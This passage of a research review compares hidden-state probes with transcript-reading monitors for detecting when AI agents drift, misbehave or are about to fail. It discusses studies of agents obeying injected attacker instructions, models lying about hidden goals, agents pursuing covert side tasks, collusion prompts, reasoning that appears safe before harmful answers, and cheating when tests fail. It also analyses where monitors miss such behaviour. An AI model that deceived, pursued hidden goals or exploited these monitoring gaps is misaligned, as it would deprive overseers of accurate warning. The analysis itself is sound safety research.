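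They did test whether the measures could help a live agent. When a measure crossed a threshold, the model switched to a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. The table shows success averaged over the airline and retail tasks for two Qwen3 models.

| When the model reasons at length | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| On the first two turns | 34.9% |
| On every turn | 35.3% |
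| On the first two turns and when curvature is low | 39.4% |
| On the first two turns and when variance slope is high | 38.1% |

The paper's main result, an increase from 24.1% to 39.6%, uses the better of the two triggers in each setting. Most of that increase comes from reasoning on the first two turns, before either measure is available. The curvature trigger adds about 4.5 points. Liang and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the most successful, so some of the remaining gain may be due to chance.

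The variance-slope trigger fires when the slope is high, yet high slopes were more common in successful runs. The trigger still improved performance, which suggests that extra reasoning can help even when the trigger does not pick out runs that are about to fail. Comparing it with a trigger that fires as often but at random turns would show how much the choice of turn matters.

These studies also differ on whether trouble shows up as more movement or less. Kulkarni's attacks produced more movement than harmless chats, whereas Liang and colleagues' failed runs spread out less. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in a model's visible replies. Over 100 turns, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last 20, while a measure of how stable its replies were rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that flagged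 only falling stability would have missed the drop in accuracy. The settings are different enough that these results don't contradict one another, but they give no general rule for which way a measure should move before an agent drifts.

### Gradual and sudden change

The amount of warning also depends on whether the measure rises gradually or jumps. Suppose an agent leaves its task when some internal measure reaches 1. In one run, the measure rises by 0.1 per step and reaches 1 at step 10. An alarm threshold of 0.5 gives five steps of warning, and a threshold of 0.3 gives seven but causes more false alarms. In another run, the measure stays at 0 through step 9 and jumps to 1 at step 10. Any threshold between 0 and 1 then triggers the alarm at step 10, just as the agent leaves its task, so lowering the threshold gives no extra warning.

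A small exploratory study found that when Llama-3.1-70B stopped following its instructions, it usually did so suddenly. The author held 26 long conversations with the model. In 14 of them, it was told never to use contractions such as "don't", and the other 12 tested safety instructions under pressure. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 conversations, and the author classified 20 of these breaks as sharp. They happened most often around turn 10.

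Hidden states at turn 5 predicted with 71.4% accuracy whether the model would eventually break its instructions. The test probably used the 14 conversations about contractions, since 71.4% is 10 out of 14 and all 12 safety conversations ended in a violation. Nine of those 14 ended in a violation, so predicting a violation every time would have been right nine times. If the test did use those conversations, the early signal added only one correct prediction, after a search through many layers.

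The breaks may also have been more gradual inside the model than they appeared. The author recorded hidden states only every five turns, so a change that built up over four turns could look like a single jump. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the hidden states changed one or two turns before the model used its first contraction.

Some systems approach a sudden change gradually. As they near the tipping point, they take longer to recover from small disturbances, so their variance and autocorrelation rise. Boettiger and Hastings examined these warning signs. If an agent's breaks worked this way, its hidden states might become more variable beforehand. A check for rising variance in the 26 conversations found none, but for a break around turn 10, there were at most two earlier readings per conversation, too few to see a trend.

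A sudden internal change can still give warning if the agent's behavior changes later. Shen and colleagues found some evidence of such delays by restarting failed coding runs from different steps. In 17 of their 47 failed runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total decline in the agent's chance of success. In one run, the chance fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when a file search led the agent toward the wrong part of the program. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. The point after which success was very unlikely came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

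If hidden states change when the agent adopts the wrong idea, a monitor might have several steps in which to act. Shen and colleagues did not record hidden states, so their results only suggest which steps to check for such a change. The exact step is also uncertain. In simulations based on their measured curves, the method identified the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time.

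Very early changes create a different problem, because a monitor that looks for change needs a normal period as a baseline. In Shen and colleagues' runs, the largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy fell within the first 20 turns even when the tasks did not get harder, before a detector could establish a baseline. Lu and colleagues found that projections in therapy and philosophy conversations sometimes started low instead of falling. The baseline could come from other runs, but then the monitor, like Probe A, might respond only to differences between tasks.

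## Does a probe warn earlier than the transcript?

Even if an internal measure changes before an agent's behavior does, someone reading the transcript might already have been able to see the drift coming. A probe is worth the extra work only if it warns sooner than a good text monitor, uses less compute, or raises fewer false alarms.

### What a hidden state can add to the text

Once training has fixed a model's weights, its hidden states depend only on the text it has read and written so far. If O is that text and A is the hidden state, then A = f(O), where f is the computation that the weights define. Gao expresses the consequence as

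I(Y; A | O) = 0

Here Y is what the agent does later, and the left side is the information A adds about Y once O is known. It is zero because anyone with the full text and the weights could rerun the model and recompute A. Any alarm rule based on hidden states is therefore also a rule based on text, so no probe can beat the best possible text monitor.

The best possible text monitor may be far better than any existing one, though. The question "What is 37 × 43?" determines the answer, 1,591, but reading the answer takes less work than calculating it. Similarly, hidden states may contain a conclusion that the model has drawn from a long context but not yet written, and a linear probe can read it with one dot product. Gao found that recording one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time.

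The argument does not apply to a text monitor that lacks the weights or part of the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compares two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so its denial is a lie. A probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although nothing in the text showed which model was lying. This could help auditors find out what training has done to a model. It is less relevant to drift within a run, where the operator compares many runs of one agent with the same weights.

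Missing text is a more common problem. If the operator withholds the agent's system prompt or written reasoning from the text monitor, a probe may do better simply because the agent's hidden states reflect that text.

### What no monitor can know in advance

An agent's current hidden states don't fully determine what it will do later, because software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes, and tools return results that neither the model nor the monitor has seen. If an agent will cheat only when a test fails, its hidden states cannot reveal whether it will cheat until the test has run. Before then, they can at most reveal what it would do if the test passed and what it would do if the test failed.

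Gao's test of hidden attacks shows how much chance can affect an agent's behavior. The agent attempted each case up to ten times, with random sampling. In 31 of 82 cases, it carried out the attacker's instruction in some attempts and not in others. Some attempts had probably diverged before the monitor took its reading, and the hidden states could reflect those differences, but no monitor could detect from that reading differences that arose later.

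This puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that at step 5, half of all runs have a 20% chance of drifting later and the other half have a 60% chance. A perfect monitor would know each run's chance exactly, and there would be nothing more to know. The high-risk half supplies three-quarters of the runs that drift and one-third of those that don't, so the perfect monitor's AUROC is

0.75 × 0.67 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.67) = 0.71

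A probe with an AUROC of 0.71 could therefore be as good as possible. An AUROC near 1 several steps ahead would mean the outcome was already almost settled, and the transcript may then show why.

### Similar documents, similar states

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of hidden states with visible text. It tests whether repeated runs of a task reach similar hidden states early, and whether that similarity predicts how much the runs will vary. An agent built on Llama-3.1-70B searched for documents to answer 100 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark. It attempted each question ten times, with a limit of 25 steps.

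For each question, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of step 4 in every run and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. They measured variability as the standard deviation of the run lengths divided by their mean. For example, three runs of 4, 5 and 6 steps have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 5, so their variability is 0.2.

Runs varied less on questions with more similar hidden states (r = −0.35). Mehta and Datta found this correlation by searching 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained significant after they corrected for the search.

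However, the text that the agent retrieved in its first three steps predicted variability better than its hidden states did. The similarity of the words in that text across runs, measured with TF-IDF, had a correlation of −0.63 with variability. Text similarity accounted for about 40% of the variation, compared with 12% for hidden-state similarity, and was available a step earlier. Controlling for text similarity reduced the association with hidden states to near zero (partial r = 0.09).

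The formula for a partial correlation shows why:

partial r = (r_HV − r_HT × r_TV) / √((1 − r_HT²)(1 − r_TV²))

The published values imply a correlation of about 0.64 between hidden-state similarity and text similarity. Multiplying this by the correlation between text similarity and variability gives about −0.40, so text similarity alone would produce a slightly stronger association between hidden-state similarity and variability than the −0.35 observed. The simplest explanation is that runs in which the agent reads similar pages produce similar hidden states and similar later behavior.

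That may not be the whole explanation, because hidden-state similarity still predicted variability among the 28 questions with the most similar text (r = −0.47). But across the full set of questions, an operator would have predicted variability better by comparing search results.

The association between hidden states and variability also appeared with Qwen-2.5-72B (r = −0.65), with Phi-3-Medium (r = −0.36), and with Llama on 50 questions from another benchmark, StrategyQA (r = −0.83). These replications make it unlikely that the original result was due to chance. They don't show that hidden states carry information beyond the text, because the comparison with the text comes from Llama's HotpotQA runs. In those runs, the association was strong for easy questions (r = −0.57) and absent for hard ones (r = −0.02).

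Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that uses three partial runs of a question to predict whether the full runs will vary. Its AUROC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.94), rising to 0.97 with all ten runs. These figures appear to cover only the most and least variable fifths of the questions. When the questions were split at the median instead, the same features gave an AUROC of 0.73 with ten runs. Mehta and Datta compared the monitor with simple measures such as question length, which performed close to chance, but not with the similarity of the retrieved text.

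The measure also does not detect mistakes. Average similarity was 0.93 for 21 questions that the agent usually got wrong in the same way and 0.90 for 62 that it usually got right, and the difference was not significant. An agent that drifts in the same way on every attempt would therefore look stable. Similarity can also rise without the runs becoming less variable, as it did, from 0.922 to 0.979, when the researchers inserted the same neutral text into every run at step 3.

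### Probes against readers of the same reasoning

Probes have beaten text-based predictors in other studies, but some of those predictors were weak, such as the token probabilities, lengths and error counts in *Doomed from the Start*. The HACKTRACE monitor did not have such a clear advantage on finished runs, where adding features of the visible files improved it.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used much stronger baselines in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They gave harmful requests to small reasoning models and tried to predict from the written reasoning whether the final response would be safe. They compared a linear probe with GPT-4.1, o4-mini, fine-tuned text classifiers and seven computer science graduate students. After training on 100 examples, the probe had the highest F1 score on a 60-example test, even though GPT-4.1 had the same 100 examples in its prompt.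 The probe could also predict the safety of a response up to 50 sentences ahead from the first 20 sentences of reasoning.

The size of the advantage depends on the measure. F1, unlike AUPRC, depends on the chosen threshold. The table compares the probe with the best automated text method on one benchmark, StrongReject.

| Model | Probe F1 | Best text F1 | Probe AUPRC | Best text AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
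| s1.1-7B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

For two of the three models, a text classifier had an AUPRC at least as high as the probe's, so much of the probe's lead in F1 on those models may come from a better threshold. The best text classifiers on that measure were built to judge harmful responses, and setting new thresholds for them on the training examples might have closed part of the gap.

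Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a clearer lead for probes over the written reasoning in *Reasoning Theater*. They compared probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same partial reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start of its reasoning, well before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved at almost the same rate. With another model, GPT-OSS 120B, some gap between the methods remained on the science questions.

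Boppana and colleagues let Gemini decline to answer when the reasoning did not yet indicate a choice, which discouraged it from solving the questions itself. The comparison therefore measures when the reasoning reveals the answer, though a capable reader might have guessed it sooner. Interrupting the reasoning model and asking for its answer also worked early on the general-knowledge questions, without a probe. If agents are similar, probes may have a larger lead on decisions that need little reasoning than on decisions the model has to work out.

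Written reasoning can also mislead a reader. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) tested seven reasoning models on two sets of prompts. In 3–12% of samples, depending on the model and prompts, the reasoning appeared safe but the final response was harmful. Three other language models read the reasoning and predicted whether the response would be harmful, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.88. Probes that combined hidden states from the whole prompt and reasoning scored 0.79 to 0.97, but probes that used only the last token averaged 0.72, worse than most of the language-model judges.

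At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught about 40% of the cases in which safe-looking reasoning preceded a harmful response. A reader of the reasoning would probably miss these cases, but the probes had the advantage of training on labeled examples of harmful content. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the probes on a different collection of prompts, AUROCs ranged from 0.31, which is worse than guessing, to 0.88.

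### Warnings from actions alone

A monitor can give several steps of warning without reading an agent's hidden states or reasoning. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies sequences of actions that look routine one at a time but add up to a violation. For example, an agent reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails the file outside the company.

Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. The researchers used recorded runs to estimate the chance of moving from each level to every other in one step.

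From the mild level, an agent had a 74% chance of staying there, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of committing a violation. From elevated, the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The chance that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

The monitor repeats this calculation over a longer horizon, using separate estimates for each of four task categories, and raises an alarm when the chance crosses a threshold. On 72 test runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, it caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). The alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Claude Haiku, judging one action at a time, caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs.

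The task category alone can explain most of this success. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in 180 of 200 runs on communication and data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of 157 on system administration and debugging. An alarm at step 1 of every communication or data-handling run would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and interrupt 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). These rates are close to the monitor's, and the warning comes earlier. Like Probe A, this rule would not distinguish between two attempts at the same task.

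The labels also favor the monitor because they come largely from the same rules it uses to track risk. Those rules record that an agent sent an email after reading private data, but not whether the email contained any of that data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of the violations may have been harmless.

Other results suggest that early warning from visible text is difficult. On *HINTBench* (2026), the best text monitor's F1 score was 0.80 on complete runs and 0.64 on partial ones, even though the partial unsafe runs included the first risky action. On *CatchBench* (2026), a method that analyzes how an agent's steps depend on one another predicted failure from the first 25% of a run with an AUROC of 0.742, versus 0.629 for a simpler baseline, but the 25% point can't be located until the run ends.

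### Internal change with a harmless cause

The idea of measuring how new input changes a model's hidden states goes back to Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*. They recorded the hidden state at the last token after the model had read the user's request, then again after it had read a retrieved document, and subtracted:

change = h_after − h_before

A linear probe used this difference to detect instructions that an attacker had hidden in the document, with an AUROC above 0.99 on six models. The probe can raise an alarm before the model responds, which could be useful. But its labels record whether the document contains an instruction, not whether the model later follows it. A monitor that reads the text could also find the instruction. The probe outperformed two text classifiers designed to detect such attacks, but this isn't evidence that the model had begun to drift.

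Monitoring such changes also requires knowing how much change is normal. A fine-tuning study shows how large harmless changes can be. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Kaplan projected each version's hidden states onto directions for traits such as power-seeking, and separately tested how often the model declined resources or influence it didn't need.

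Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking projection about twice as far as adding harmful content did, but it did not make the model's behavior less aligned. Suppose the correct advice moves the projection by 2 units and the harmful content moves it by 1 more. An alarm that sounds after 1 unit of change from the original model would flag both versions. Isolating the effect of the harmful content requires comparing the two versions with each other. For drift within a run, the equivalent would be a comparison with a run of the same length on a similar task in which the agent does not drift.

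Kaplan's results also seem at first to show an internal change that is not visible in the model's answers. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the power-seeking projection had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100% harmful answers. But when the model reasoned before answering, its answers were only 1.2 percentage points less aligned than those of the version trained only on correct advice.

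But Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning switched off. In that condition, the model's answers were 30 points less aligned, which is also 71% of the full change, so the answers showed the change about as well as the hidden states did. An operator who tested the model only with reasoning on would have missed the change, but could have found it without a probe by switching reasoning off.

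A text comparison can also expose a problem with a probe's labels. In a small exploratory experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 200 prompts, half of which instructed it to collude. Probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt only weakly, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.66, and averages of 0.55 to 0.63 when the researchers kept whole scenarios out of training. A simple word-count classifier separated the prompts clearly, because the collusion prompts named the option that the agent should promote. The labels recorded which instruction the model had received, so even perfect accuracy would not have shown that a probe detected collusion.

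### The comparison a fair test needs

Gao comes closest to testing probes and text monitors on equal terms. In each of three settings, both kinds of monitor made predictions for the same cases, and Gao set their thresholds on separate data with a target of at most 5% false alarms. The text monitor used word features in all three settings and added forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model in the last two. The table shows the share of positive cases that each monitor caught.

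| What the monitor had to detect | Text | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-stakes request | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| A coming refusal | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| An agent about to carry out an attacker's instruction | 5% | 5% | 3% |

The probe improved detection when the monitor read a single prompt, though a stronger text monitor might have narrowed the gap. It did not improve detection for the agent. With a target of 10% false alarms, the agent's text monitor caught 22 of the 38 positive cases and the probe caught 20, but both raised false alarms in nearly 20% of the cases with a safe attempt. With so few positive cases, a modest advantage for either monitor could have gone unnoticed.

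In Gao's fourth setting, a browser agent, there was too little data to compare the probe's alarms with the text monitor's. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 independent task templates with safe attempts for setting thresholds, and Gao had only 23. The probe did have a slightly higher AUROC than the text monitor (0.874 against 0.850).

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a larger advantage for probes in agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not request, and the probe compared the hidden states for the answers "Yes" and "No". On one set of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that did not read the agent's reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the best probe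 for Qwen3.5-397B caught a larger share of the steps from the start of the side task onward than a text monitor using Kimi K3, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a probe can outperform a capable text monitor once an agent has begun to misbehave, but not that it can warn earlier. Steps before the onset were labeled as negative examples, so an alarm even one step early would have counted as a false alarm. The text monitors also didn't see the agent's system prompt, whereas the hidden states could reflect any instructions in it.

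A fair test of early warning would work as follows:

1. At each step, give the text monitor everything the agent has read and written so far, including its instructions and reasoning.
2. Use a capable language model as the text monitor, and train or prompt it with the same labeled runs as the probe.
3. Set both thresholds on separate runs, for the same false-alarm rate per run.
4. Start both monitors at step 1 of the same new runs, with several attempts at each task, and record when each first fires.
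5. Compare the two monitors' false-alarm rates, how many drifting runs each catches before the onset, and how early.

For a run that both monitors catch, the probe's extra warning is

extra warning = t_text − t_probe

If the probe fires at step 6, the text monitor fires at step 8, and drift begins at step 9, the probe has a lead time of three steps but warns only two steps earlier than the text monitor. This difference is undefined for drifting runs that only one monitor catches, so those runs need a separate count. Comparing the text monitor with a third monitor that uses both the hidden states and the text would show whether the hidden states add useful information, even if the probe alone performs worse than the text monitor.

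*PrefixGuard* (2026) tests a monitor that reads agent transcripts for signs of task failure. On four agent benchmarks, it measures the share of failed runs the monitor catches, how early the monitor first raises an alarm, and the share of successful runs it wrongly flags. To compare a probe with this monitor, researchers could record hidden states during similar runs of agents built on open models and score the probe on the same measures.
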